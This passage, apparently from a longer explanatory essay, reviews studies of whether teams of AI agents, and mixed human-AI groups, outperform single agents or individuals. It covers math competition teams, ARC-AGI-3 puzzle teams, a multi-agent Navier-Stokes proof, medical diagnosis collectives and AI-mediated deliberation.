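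Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, ran such a test on meta-analyses in economics, papers that combine the results of many earlier studies. They built two debate tools, expected them to win, and registered their plans in advance. Researchers who had written 44 such papers ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. These researchers didn't know which system had written which report, and the reports had the same format and similar lengths.

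The authors preferred the report a leading model wrote in a single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places above one debate tool's report and 0.57 places above the other's, although the second tool used about thirty times as many tokens. Both differences were statistically significant.

Keeping the reports the same length may have put the debate tools at a disadvantage, since a debate that finds more problems needs more room to describe them. The result also applies to finished papers, and discussion might be more useful for early drafts. Still, the people ranking the reports knew the papers as well as anyone could, and the group wasn't limited to the same computing budget as the single agent.

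Using Google's Gemini as the judge would have reversed the result, putting the more expensive debate tool first. Gemini had written none of the reports. Many comparisons of AI systems rely on AI judges when there is no answer key, so some reported gains from debate may reflect what those judges tend to rate highly.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. *PACE* (2026) argues that Tran and Kiela and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reached different conclusions because they used different kinds of task, and because one matched thinking tokens while the other matched rounds of work. Finding the birthplace of a director's wife requires steps in a fixed order, so splitting the question among agents only adds messages, but agents can research the parts of a financial analysis at the same time. The same number of rounds can also involve very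 different amounts of text.

The choice of baseline explains much of the remaining difference in results. Mixture-of-agents beat voting when run on a model that couldn't improve its answers by working longer, whereas most of the groups that lost to one long chain of thought used models that could. Since reasoning models are now standard, a single long chain is usually the more relevant baseline.

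Both kinds of study also suggest that groups need large computing budgets. In Tran and Kiela's averages, the single agent's lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6 as the limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, partly because the single agent had stopped improving. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, voting levelled off while mixture-of-agents kept improving. A group might therefore overtake a single agent once more compute no longer helps the single agent, but neither study used enough compute to find out. Tran and Kiela's largest limit was 10,000 tokens for a whole group, while OpenAI's agents used an average of 13 million each on the equations of fluid flow.

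## Can a group of AI agents solve what none of its members can?

Groups of AI agents have solved problems that every member got wrong alone. Showing that no member could have solved them is harder, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Two studies from September 2026 come closest to showing this. In one, agents learned from practice how to work together, and in the other, they shared a log and could measure their progress. OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, announced the same month, produced a far more important result than either study, but OpenAI ran no comparison that would show what the group contributed.

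### A team that learned how to work together

Pappu and colleagues, who call joint reasoning "collaborative computation", built a team from three models released in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They avoided stronger models because those already solve most of the test problems alone, which leaves a team little room to do better.

The team practised on 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At first, its members answered separately, discussed for two rounds, then voted. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcript, looked for what had gone wrong and proposed up to three changes to the procedure. The team tried each new version on the same problem. If a version solved it, the team also tried that version on five other practice problems. After six rounds of revision for every problem, the researchers used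 the practice results to choose ten procedures that complemented one another, and made no further changes.

The procedures contain no solutions to particular problems. In one, an agent must argue against whatever the group agrees on. In another, each member tries a different method, such as algebra or geometry, before they compare results. A third deals with DeepSeek, whose working often differed from the others', sometimes because it included a case they had missed and sometimes because it contained a mistake. DeepSeek presents its working, and the other two recheck the disputed steps without it.

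The team runs all ten procedures on a new problem and gets ten written solutions. Then o3-mini judges them, with instructions to look for faulty steps in each solution and not to solve the problem itself.

The researchers tested the team on other AIME problems, on HMMT (a harder competition) and on a set of physics problems. In the compute-matched comparison, o3-mini alone played every role in the ten procedures, using about as much compute as the whole team.

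| Percentage correct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member, one answer | 64.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 48.8 |
| o3-mini playing every role | 74.0 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Routing oracle | 73.3 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 59.0 |
| The team | 84.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |

On average, the team did better than both its strongest member and a single agent with the same compute, so it meets standards 2 and 3. Its lead over the single agent is uneven. The two tied on HMMT, and on AIME 2026 the gap was less than one problem out of 30. The physics comparison is slightly unfair to the single agent, because the researchers used o3-mini for that role even though Claude was the team's strongest member in physics.

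Using different models seems to have mattered more than using several agents. Three copies of o3-mini running the same procedures averaged 56.0 per cent, slightly less than one o3-mini playing every role.

### A problem that all three got wrong

Problem 6 from the February 2026 HMMT shows how the team could reach an answer that no member had. The last step was to count the divisors of a large number. All three models gave wrong answers at first, but o3-mini found the central idea, a pattern in the prime factors that stays the same throughout the process in the problem. From this it worked out that the number was

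2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23.

One counts the divisors by adding 1 to each exponent and multiplying the results. Six primes have an exponent of 1, but o3-mini counted five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,920. DeepSeek pointed out the sixth, which doubles the total to 3,840. Claude rechecked the exponents of 2, 3 and 5, and o3-mini wrote up the correct answer.

A routing oracle could not have found 3,840, since none of the first three responses contained it. The exchange resembles Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzle, in which one person solves the first stage and someone else the second. But o3-mini had already done the difficult part, and its mistake was in counting to six, which it can presumably do. On another try, it might have reached the answer without help.

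One AIME 2026 problem concerned a triangle whose lengths had to be whole numbers, and the team's leading answer was 49. After o3-mini pointed out that this answer made one length 1.4, Claude worked out that one of the sides had to be a multiple of 10, which gave 245. DeepSeek confirmed that no smaller answer would work. The objection exposed an error and also led Claude to a condition the team had missed.

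### Would more tries close the gap?

The routing oracle in this comparison had only one answer from each member. The team's ten procedures have 23 phases in total, so on every problem each member responds at least 22 times after its first answer.

The members might have found some of the team's extra answers alone if they had been given as many tries. In the table, o3-mini working alone beat the oracle on AIME 2024, AIME 2026 and HMMT, in one case by more than ten points. So a team's score above this oracle doesn't by itself show that interaction produced the extra answers.

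The oracle missed 41 per cent of the problems. Further solo tries would have to solve about a fifth of those to match the team's score of 66.7 per cent. But the team's judge failed to select some of the correct solutions the team wrote. With a perfect judge, the team would have scored 75.2 per cent, which is the fairer comparison because the oracle also selects perfectly. Further solo tries would have to solve about two fifths of the missed problems to match that score.

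The strongest evidence for the team comes from AIME 2025, where it scored 60.8 per cent, while ten tries and a majority vote raised o3-mini's score only from 40.0 to 44.4 per cent. More tries by o3-mini probably wouldn't explain the gap, although a vote can discard correct answers that came up only once or twice, and Claude or DeepSeek might have solved some of the problems on a later try. Having each member attempt every problem alone 20 or 30 times would test this. Until someone does, the team has met standard 4 only against members with one try each. Its published solutions fall well short of standard 5 because they use ordinary competition mathematics.

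### When the right answer is hard to recognise

A second team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 learned its own procedures from 25 questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It averaged 72.8 per cent across GPQA, a test of general knowledge and a test of logic. Its strongest member scored 65.9, but Gemini playing every role scored 72.1, almost as much as the team. The routing oracle scored 79.6, so the team did not meet standard 4 by this measure.

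For 87.9 per cent of the questions, at least one of the team's ten solutions was correct. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the team could produce correct reasoning but often failed to recognise it. The figure probably overstates how often the team reasoned correctly, because the questions are multiple choice. If a question has four options and the ten solutions include two of them, one will be correct half the time by chance.

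The researchers then measured demonstrability on all eight tests. They had ten small or older models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution that a team had produced for the same problem. On AIME 2026, these judges picked the correct solution 69 per cent of the time, and the team beat its strongest member by 29.0 points, its largest gain. On the physics problems, the judges were right only 42 per cent of the time, and the team gained 6.1 points. When the researchers ranked the tests by demonstrability and by the team's gain, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order.

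This fits what psychologists found in human groups, but the evidence is weaker than the number makes it look. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and on seven of the eight tests the judges scored between 42 and 56, so small differences determine much of the ranking. The top three tests in both rankings are the three years of AIME, which are all one kind of test. The tests also differed in how much room they left for improvement, and ranking them by how many questions the strongest member got wrong gives a correlation of 0.76 with the same gains. A better experiment, which Pappu and colleagues suggest as future work, would keep the problems fixed, make correct reasoning easier to check, and see whether the team improved.

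### Five agents that matched 33

Demonstrability is much less of a problem when agents can see their progress as they work. Park and colleagues, who designed the shared log and score board, tested teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent that clears a level can tell that it has understood something.

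The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study compares best@k, the best result of *k* agents working separately, with team@k, the result of *k* agents that communicate. These are the shares of trials in which at least one agent finished the whole game, averaged over 25 games:

| Number of agents | Separate (best@k) | Communicating (team@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
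| 13 | 4.7% | not tested |
| 33 | 8.1% | not tested |

Five communicating agents did about as well as 33 separate ones. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but the 33 used 4.9 times as many as the team. The team therefore used as many tokens as seven to ten separate agents, depending on which comparison is used. Judging by the study's success counts, a group of that size would have finished only 3 or 4 per cent of games. So the team meets standard 3 against separate attempts with the same compute.

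Most games were too hard for both the team and the separate agents, and all of the team's complete solutions came from four games. The most striking result was on a game called LP85, which no agent finished in 64 solo trials but the team of five finished in 13 of 20. The 33 separate agents matched the team's average by finishing other games more often.

Even 64 failures in a row don't prove that a solo agent can't finish LP85. If its chance of success were 4.6 per cent, it would still fail every time in about one set of 64 trials out of 20:

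(1 − 0.046)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.05.

Five separate agents with that chance would have at least one success

1 − (1 − 0.046)⁵ ≈ 21 per cent

of the time. The team did far better than that, and 20 trials are enough to rule out luck as the explanation. But if the solo rate really were 4.6 per cent, 23 separate agents would do as well as the team. LP85 is strong evidence that communication made success much more likely, and weaker evidence that it made success possible.

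Giving a single agent five times the usual number of moves did not help, and its success rate never exceeded 10 per cent on any level of LP85. But five communicating agents did worse than a single agent when they had to share the moves normally allowed to one. They also did worse than agents working separately until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

The solo agents may have needed better notes more than colleagues. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI nearly tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, by changing two settings so that the model could keep its private reasoning between moves and condensed old moves instead of losing them. A team's log similarly preserves findings that an agent might otherwise lose. Solo agents in Park and colleagues' study could also write files, but the instructions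 to record evidence and failures were in the teams' prompt. A solo agent required to keep the same log would make a better comparison.

Newer models don't need a team for these games. According to Park and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3. They chose a weaker model to measure the effect of communication. LP85 was very hard for one copy of Sonnet 4.6, but not for single agents in general.

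### Why sharing progress helps

Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs one hour for the first stage and nine for the second. Another needs eight hours for the first and two for the second, so each would take ten hours alone. If they share their progress, the first agent can do the first stage and the other can do the second, and together they finish in three hours.

Park and colleagues generalise this. When agents work separately, they finish when the fastest one has completed every stage, so their time is the lowest of the agents' total times. When they communicate, the whole team moves on as soon as any member completes a stage, so its time is the sum of the fastest times for each stage.

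The advantage grows quickly with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each takes an agent a random amount of time that averages one hour. With a five-hour limit, a single agent finishes about 3 per cent of the time. If five agents work separately, at least one finishes 15 per cent of the time. If the five share every advance, they finish more than 99 per cent of the time.

This is the best available explanation of how a group can solve what its members almost never solve alone. It requires no new kind of thinking, because each step is within some member's ordinary abilities. The model also depends on the assumptions that sharing takes no effort and that the agents keep searching in different directions. If all five copied one another's approach, their chance of success would fall back to 3 per cent, the same as one agent's.

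The team also needs to know when it has completed a stage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the official test ran only after the agents had finished, and the checks available along the way were often incomplete. Two communicating agents solved 60.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 62.4 per cent for the better of two separate attempts. There were only a few trials, so the difference means little, but communication brought no visible benefit.

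### Two new records

Park and colleagues also tried two research problems on which agents could measure their progress at any time. One was to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The best published score was 0.894. In three-hour runs with Sonnet 4.6, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, while the best of 60 solo agents, using the same total agent-hours, scored 0.883.

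The winning team's log shows how the members built on one another's work. One agent proposed placing each shape where it would touch as many other shapes as possible, but its program was slow and the score hardly improved for half an hour. A teammate read the proposal and, without looking at the original code, wrote a version fast enough to compare every way of turning each shape. The third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best solo agent also tried placing shapes by contact but did not get the same results.

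The comparison uses the best run on each side, so the result depends a good deal on chance. When the researchers gave two teams of four Sonnet agents up to 72 hours, the better team scored 0.910, less than the best team had achieved in three hours. It still beat the best of 12 solo agents, which scored 0.891.

The other problem was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together produced a 1,957-byte program in 96 hours. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution the researchers knew of was 2,461 bytes. When the team's record was 1,970 bytes, one of its agents was behind with a 1,993-byte design. That agent combined its design with a teammate's to reach 1,959 bytes, and the teammate saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the numbers.

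Both teams beat separate agents with similar resources, which meets standard 3, and both found results that no solo agent reached, which supports standard 4. The size of the digit team's lead is uncertain because there was only one such team and four solo runs. The human record also came from a single open-source project, which the researchers compressed themselves. Standard 5 is harder to argue for because the programs, though new, combine familiar techniques, such as reusing the same filters and storing numbers with less precision.

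### The equations of fluid flow

The clearest case of a group of agents finding a new result is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

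On 1 September, OpenAI began running a new internal model on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier problems. The agents worked in groups and could message only members of their own group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, researchers asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and add them to the other groups' prompts. The group that found the proof had received insights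 this way.

The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. That is one message per 48,000 tokens, so nearly all of the text was private work. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form a computer could check.

The agents almost certainly meet standard 1. One agent writing at the same speed would need about a century to produce 130 billion tokens, although it might need far fewer. There is no evidence either way on standards 2 to 4, because OpenAI has reported no solo attempts with the same model. Noam Brown told Patel that using many agents deserved less than a tenth of the credit, but that is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

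A proper comparison would be expensive. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million. The Euler problem would be a cheaper test. OpenAI could give one agent, ten agents and 100 separate agents the same total number of tokens and see which solved it.

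The proof is new, but it may not meet standard 5, which requires that the method also be new to people. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had taken the same broad approach when using AI on closely related problems. Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of racing to overtake them after hearing rumours of their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released.

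### More agents or more time

If a large group mainly saves time, a smaller one should catch up when it has longer to work. Anthropic found this with Claude Opus 5.5. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card, where Anthropic reports its tests, shows that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. So adding agents to a group of ten or more met standard 1 and little else. Whether one agent would eventually catch up with ten is a separate question, and more relevant to what a group can do that its members can't.

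Toby Ord's "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, gives a rough idea of how much effort larger groups waste. *N* agents do as much work as *N*^λ agents would if none of their effort went to waste. These are the results across his range for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents:

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

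At λ = 0.6, 100 agents do the work of about 16, and 10,000 do the work of about 251. If OpenAI's newer model wasted effort at the same rate, one agent could have done the Navier–Stokes work in about two and a half years (251 times 88 hours). Values of λ from 0.5 to 0.7 give a range of about one to six years. This supports Brown's view that the group mainly saved time, provided a single agent could have kept making progress for that long.

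The ARC-AGI-3 experiments give a reason to doubt that. By Ord's formula, five agents should do the work of about two or three, yet Park and colleagues' teams of five matched 33 separate agents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because separate agents repeat one another's work and a single agent that works for longer does not. But on two games, the researchers also tested a single agent with five times the moves, and it did worse than the team on both, although it should have done better if λ were below 1.

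The formula assumes that extra agents add labor but can only make one another less efficient. On LP85, a stuck agent could use what another had found, and more time alone was no substitute. Understanding AI suggests that AI research may be similar, since it consists of long tasks on which agents can check their progress. If so, groups of agents may waste less effort on AI research than Ord's estimate implies.

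## What do people add when they are among the reasoners?

People can bring facts that a group of AI agents lacks, and they tend to make different mistakes than AIs do. Yet in most experiments, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two does alone. Mixed groups have beaten both their best person and their best AI mainly when the person was the stronger partner, or when people and AIs answered separately and a program combined their answers.

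### Better than a person, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and most of the AIs were specialised classifiers rather than language models. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. The true shortfall may be slightly smaller, because choosing the better partner after seeing the scores favours whichever one was lucky.

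On average, then, these combinations failed standard 2, but the results varied a great deal:

| Kind of experiment | Combination against the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The figure for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could easily be zero. The last two rows are more certain. In one set of experiments, people did two tasks using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. When they classified pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

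Both tasks left room for improvement. If the two partners' errors were independent, picking the right answer whenever either partner had it would have scored 95 per cent on the birds and 88 on the reviews. The people came close to that score on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

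The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested were probably well behind today's.

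Combinations of people and AI did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the results for groups of agents, which did best on work that splits into parts. However, the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too. Revising a draft is one way to divide the work. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. About 85 per cent of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or more, compared with 65 per cent of texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent by the AI alone.

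### Advice that is hard to judge

People often fail to benefit fully from a more accurate adviser. In a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent. Physicians without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a more structured exchange around GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinician and the AI each analysed a case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised every diagnosis. The 70 clinicians averaged 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 82 when the AI gave its opinion second and 85 when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87, more than the clinicians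 did with its help.

Clinicians also influenced the AI, so an AI that has read the clinician's answer is a poor independent check on it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first.

Giving people evidence for the advice doesn't fully solve the problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians a system that cited its sources and ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open Meta model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The study's counts imply that the system alone was right on about 88 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, so here too the AI may have been more accurate alone than the physicians were with its help.

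The citations helped physicians accept good advice, but they also made bad advice more persuasive. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician deferred to the system in 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support its answer, and in 15 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Citations seem to raise demonstrability because a reader can look at the source, but they mislead a group when the source only appears to support the claim.

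### Different mistakes

People and AIs can avoid this problem by answering separately. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the lists by scoring each diagnosis. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, weighted by how accurate that source had been on other cases.

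Suppose three equally weighted lists rank sarcoidosis, lymphoma and pneumonia first, respectively, and all three rank tuberculosis second. Tuberculosis gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1. The group's top diagnosis is then one that no member ranked first, even though the members exchanged no reasons. A group can therefore beat a routing oracle that uses only first choices just by counting its members' second choices too.

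Adding one physician to any of the models raised accuracy, even though four of the five models did better than the average physician. Adding a good model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models, so they met standard 2.

The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those misses, which for the best model is about 10 per cent of all cases. Groups of five physicians had listed it in 55 to 65 per cent of the misses.

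Physicians' and models' mistakes were only partly independent. The average physician listed the right diagnosis in 51 per cent of all cases. If the mistakes had been fully independent, that physician would also have listed it in 51 per cent of the cases a model missed. The actual figure was lower because some cases were hard for everybody. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely than two models to pick the same wrong diagnosis, so wrong votes were spread across many diseases while votes for the right one added up.

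Independent answers also help with yes-or-no decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how well the procedure would have worked using more than 41,000 earlier human judgments from ten datasets. It would have beaten giving the person the AI's advice in all ten, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

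The tree did better because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they took its advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. The second person rejected only 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80 per cent for people receiving advice, but the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The tree requires a second person's time in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

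### Whether this lasts as models improve

The confirmation tree shows how accurate an AI can become before people start to lower the result. It amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI, so two people who agree always outvote the AI. If each person is right with probability *h* on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, then when they agree they are right with probability

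*h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the limit is about 84 per cent, and an AI more accurate than that does better alone. If people are right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is 94 per cent. Mistakes that the two people share would lower these limits, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) also finds that the method seems to depend on uncorrelated decisions.

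Recent models may already have passed such limits in some kinds of diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Polish physicians with five AI systems in 150 simulated consultations. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 57 per cent of the time. Four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored from 67 to 79 per cent, and Doctorina, a medical product whose maker ran the study, scored 82 per cent.

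Doctorina was wrong in 27 cases. At least one of the other AIs was right in 19 of them, and the physicians were wrong in seven of the remaining eight, so a physician could have added at most one correct diagnosis that none of the five AIs had found. In Zöller and colleagues' study, physicians caught about a third of each model's misses, but that figure is for one model at a time and counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list. The Polish test also had only one or two physicians per case and no real patient to examine.

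A better model is not necessarily a better partner. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where only the model is wrong in 6 per cent of cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8 per cent, and both are wrong in 1.5 per cent. The clinician could correct the model in at most 6 per cent of cases. In the 14 per cent of cases where exactly one of them is right, the model would be right 57 per cent of the time.

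Suppose a later model is wrong where the clinician is right in only 1.5 per cent of cases, while the other two figures stay the same. The clinician could then correct the model in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the model would be right in 84 per cent of the cases where only one of them is right. The clinician is no worse than before, but now needs much better judgment to know when to overrule the model. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to count shared errors on their own cases before adopting a model, and to have clinicians record their own view before seeing the model's.

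### The Habermas Machine

People may also reason with one another through an AI. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which they described in *Science* in 2024, to help groups find common ground on political questions. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion.
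2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a program combines the predicted rankings to choose one.
4. The members read the chosen statement and write critiques of it.
5. The first model uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the program chooses again.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and that the AI's statements incorporated minority views as well as the majority's. The AI's lead is modest, and the human mediators were participants picked at random rather than professionals. Still, the AI can read hundreds of opinions faster than any human mediator could.

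It is less clear that the participants reasoned together. They didn't talk to one another, and the program chose drafts by how much people would like them, not by whether they were true. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground, in this sense, is what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it.

In the town that has to decide about its bus, for example, everyone might endorse the statement "We need affordable transport that all residents can use." A resident who wants to save money and another who uses a wheelchair can both endorse it without learning that wheelchair users take longer to board, which determines whether minibuses would save money. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this as a limit of the system, which looks for agreement among people who are already informed and gives them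 no new information.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the philosopher Volpe's objection to making consensus the goal. Habermas did not think people should steer a discussion towards consensus, so a system that optimises for it may get in the way of the discussion he had in mind. A defender could answer that the critiques do carry reasons between members, since the next draft may reflect them. The system could also write statements that set out exactly where a group disagrees. To test whether members had reasoned together, researchers could ask them afterwards to explain one another's reasons, or to judge a related proposal that the statement didn't cover.

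### What chess and Go players learned from AI

In chess and Go, people have learned new ideas from AI systems. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that went beyond what people knew. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

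The researchers then tested four top grandmasters on positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tested them again on new positions. All four improved, but the sample is tiny and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also selected concepts that were easy to teach, so the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero has others that people could never learn.

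The evidence from Go covers far more players but is less direct. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was. After such programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had played before. Those new moves also became more closely associated with good play.

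The players may have copied some of these moves from a program, in which case the novelty came from the program. They may also have become bolder after seeing AI systems win with moves their teachers would have called mistakes. The data show when the change happened but can't fully separate the two explanations. Only the second would mean consulting an AI changed how people think, beyond giving them better moves to remember.

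Both cases are exploratory in Boden's sense, because the rules of the games stayed the same. But the chess study comes closer to standard 5 than any of the teams of agents did, because it concerns concepts that people apparently lacked and could afterwards use in positions they hadn't seen. For a grandmaster, learning to notice a new kind of plan is arguably a small change in how to think about chess. However, a single program had found the concepts before anyone consulted it, so the exchange with people spread the new ideas but didn't produce them. The ideas could spread easily because a player who doubts a strange move can play on and see who wins. New ideas about economics or ethics usually lack such a test.

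### What accuracy can't replace

Under the rule for when to ask, better models should consult people less often about diagnoses but should still ask them for facts that only they know. A model may name a disease correctly without knowing that the patient can't take time off work or that the nearest clinic has no scanner. Zöller and colleagues point out that the right treatment can depend on local customs, the hospital and the patient's insurance.

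Values differ from local facts because the person's answer partly determines what is right. Suppose two treatments offer the same chance of survival, but one leaves the patient tired for a year and the other leaves a permanent limp. A doctor or a model can describe both accurately, but the better one depends on what the patient cares about. A model that has read about thousands of similar patients' choices might predict quite well what this patient would choose, and could remind the patient of something they would regret overlooking.

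Even a perfect prediction of what someone would choose is not their consent. A surgeon who correctly guesses that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient has the right to refuse. Berger and colleagues also note that the law can hold a human expert accountable for a decision but not an algorithm, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. That oversight does little good, though, if the person overseeing the system can't tell good advice from bad.

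Asking people takes up their time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, while each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes having AI representatives take part on their behalf. A representative could tell the town council that a resident would probably accept the minibuses, but the resident should still be able to see what it said and withdraw any agreement it gave.

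## Is legal argument a good test, and what have the tests shown?

Law is a promising test of collective reasoning because legal procedure requires people to respond to one another's arguments. Most experiments, however, have only counted correct answers to legal questions with an answer key. On the largest set of such questions, groups of agents scored about the same as a single agent, and the differences in their answers may have been due to chance.

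### Why law attracts these experiments

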